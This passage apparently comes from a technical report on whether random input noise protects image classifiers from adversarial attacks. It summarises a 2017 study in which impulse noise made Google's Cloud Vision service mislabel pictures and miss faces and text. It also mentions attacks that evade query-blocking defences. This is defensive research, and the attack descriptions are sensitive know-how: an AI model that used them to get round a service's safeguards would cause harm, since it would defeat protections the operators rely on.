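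Noise weak enough to preserve accuracy probably does little against a transferred attack. The attacker submits a single image and doesn't need to compare the model's responses, so the noise has no comparison to disrupt. The noise that restored CLIP's accuracy was also at least six times as strong as the 0.01 or 0.02 used in random noise defence. Qin and colleagues leave transfer attacks out of their study, and Ali and colleagues list them as an open problem.

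### Google's Cloud Vision service in 2017

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran tested Google's commercial image-labelling service in April 2017 and reported the results in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*. They added impulse noise to 100 ImageNet pictures in 5% steps, starting at 5%, until the service returned none of the original labels. This required 14.25% noise on average and never more than 35%. With 10% noise, the top label for a teapot became "Biology".

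The noise replaces the red, green and blue values separately, so a noise level of 14.25% affects at least one value in about 37% of pixels. On a mid-grey picture, noise at this level is about 1.6 times as strong as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.12. People could still recognise the pictures easily.

The service's face and text detection also failed. On 40 photographs of faces, it stopped detecting the face at 23.8% noise on average. In one example, it found no text in a picture with 35% noise, although the words were still easy to read. Hosseini and colleagues report similar results for Gaussian noise but give no numbers.

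They then filtered the noisy pictures before submitting them, using a weighted average of neighbouring pixels for impulse noise and a filter that removes fine detail for Gaussian noise. The service returned mostly the same labels as for the originals, and again detected the faces and read the text. They give no percentage for this recovery either.

The noise in this study was random and not fitted to the model, so the results show the errors that strong noise can cause in a service that can't handle it. A company that added such noise for security would have caused the same errors itself. The figures describe the service in April 2017 and are weak evidence about current services.

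Hosseini and colleagues used noise as the attack, so their results don't show how well it protects a commercial service. Qin, Ali, Dashtbani, Fu, Javeri and their colleagues tested noise as a defence, but only on research networks they controlled. None of these studies shows whether any company relies on input noise for security.

A service can also charge for queries, limit their number and block accounts that send many similar pictures. Noise supports these measures by making attackers send more queries. But blocking alone is unreliable. Ali and colleagues cite attacks from 2023 that got past systems designed to reject similar queries. The attacks used queries that the systems wouldn't recognise as related.
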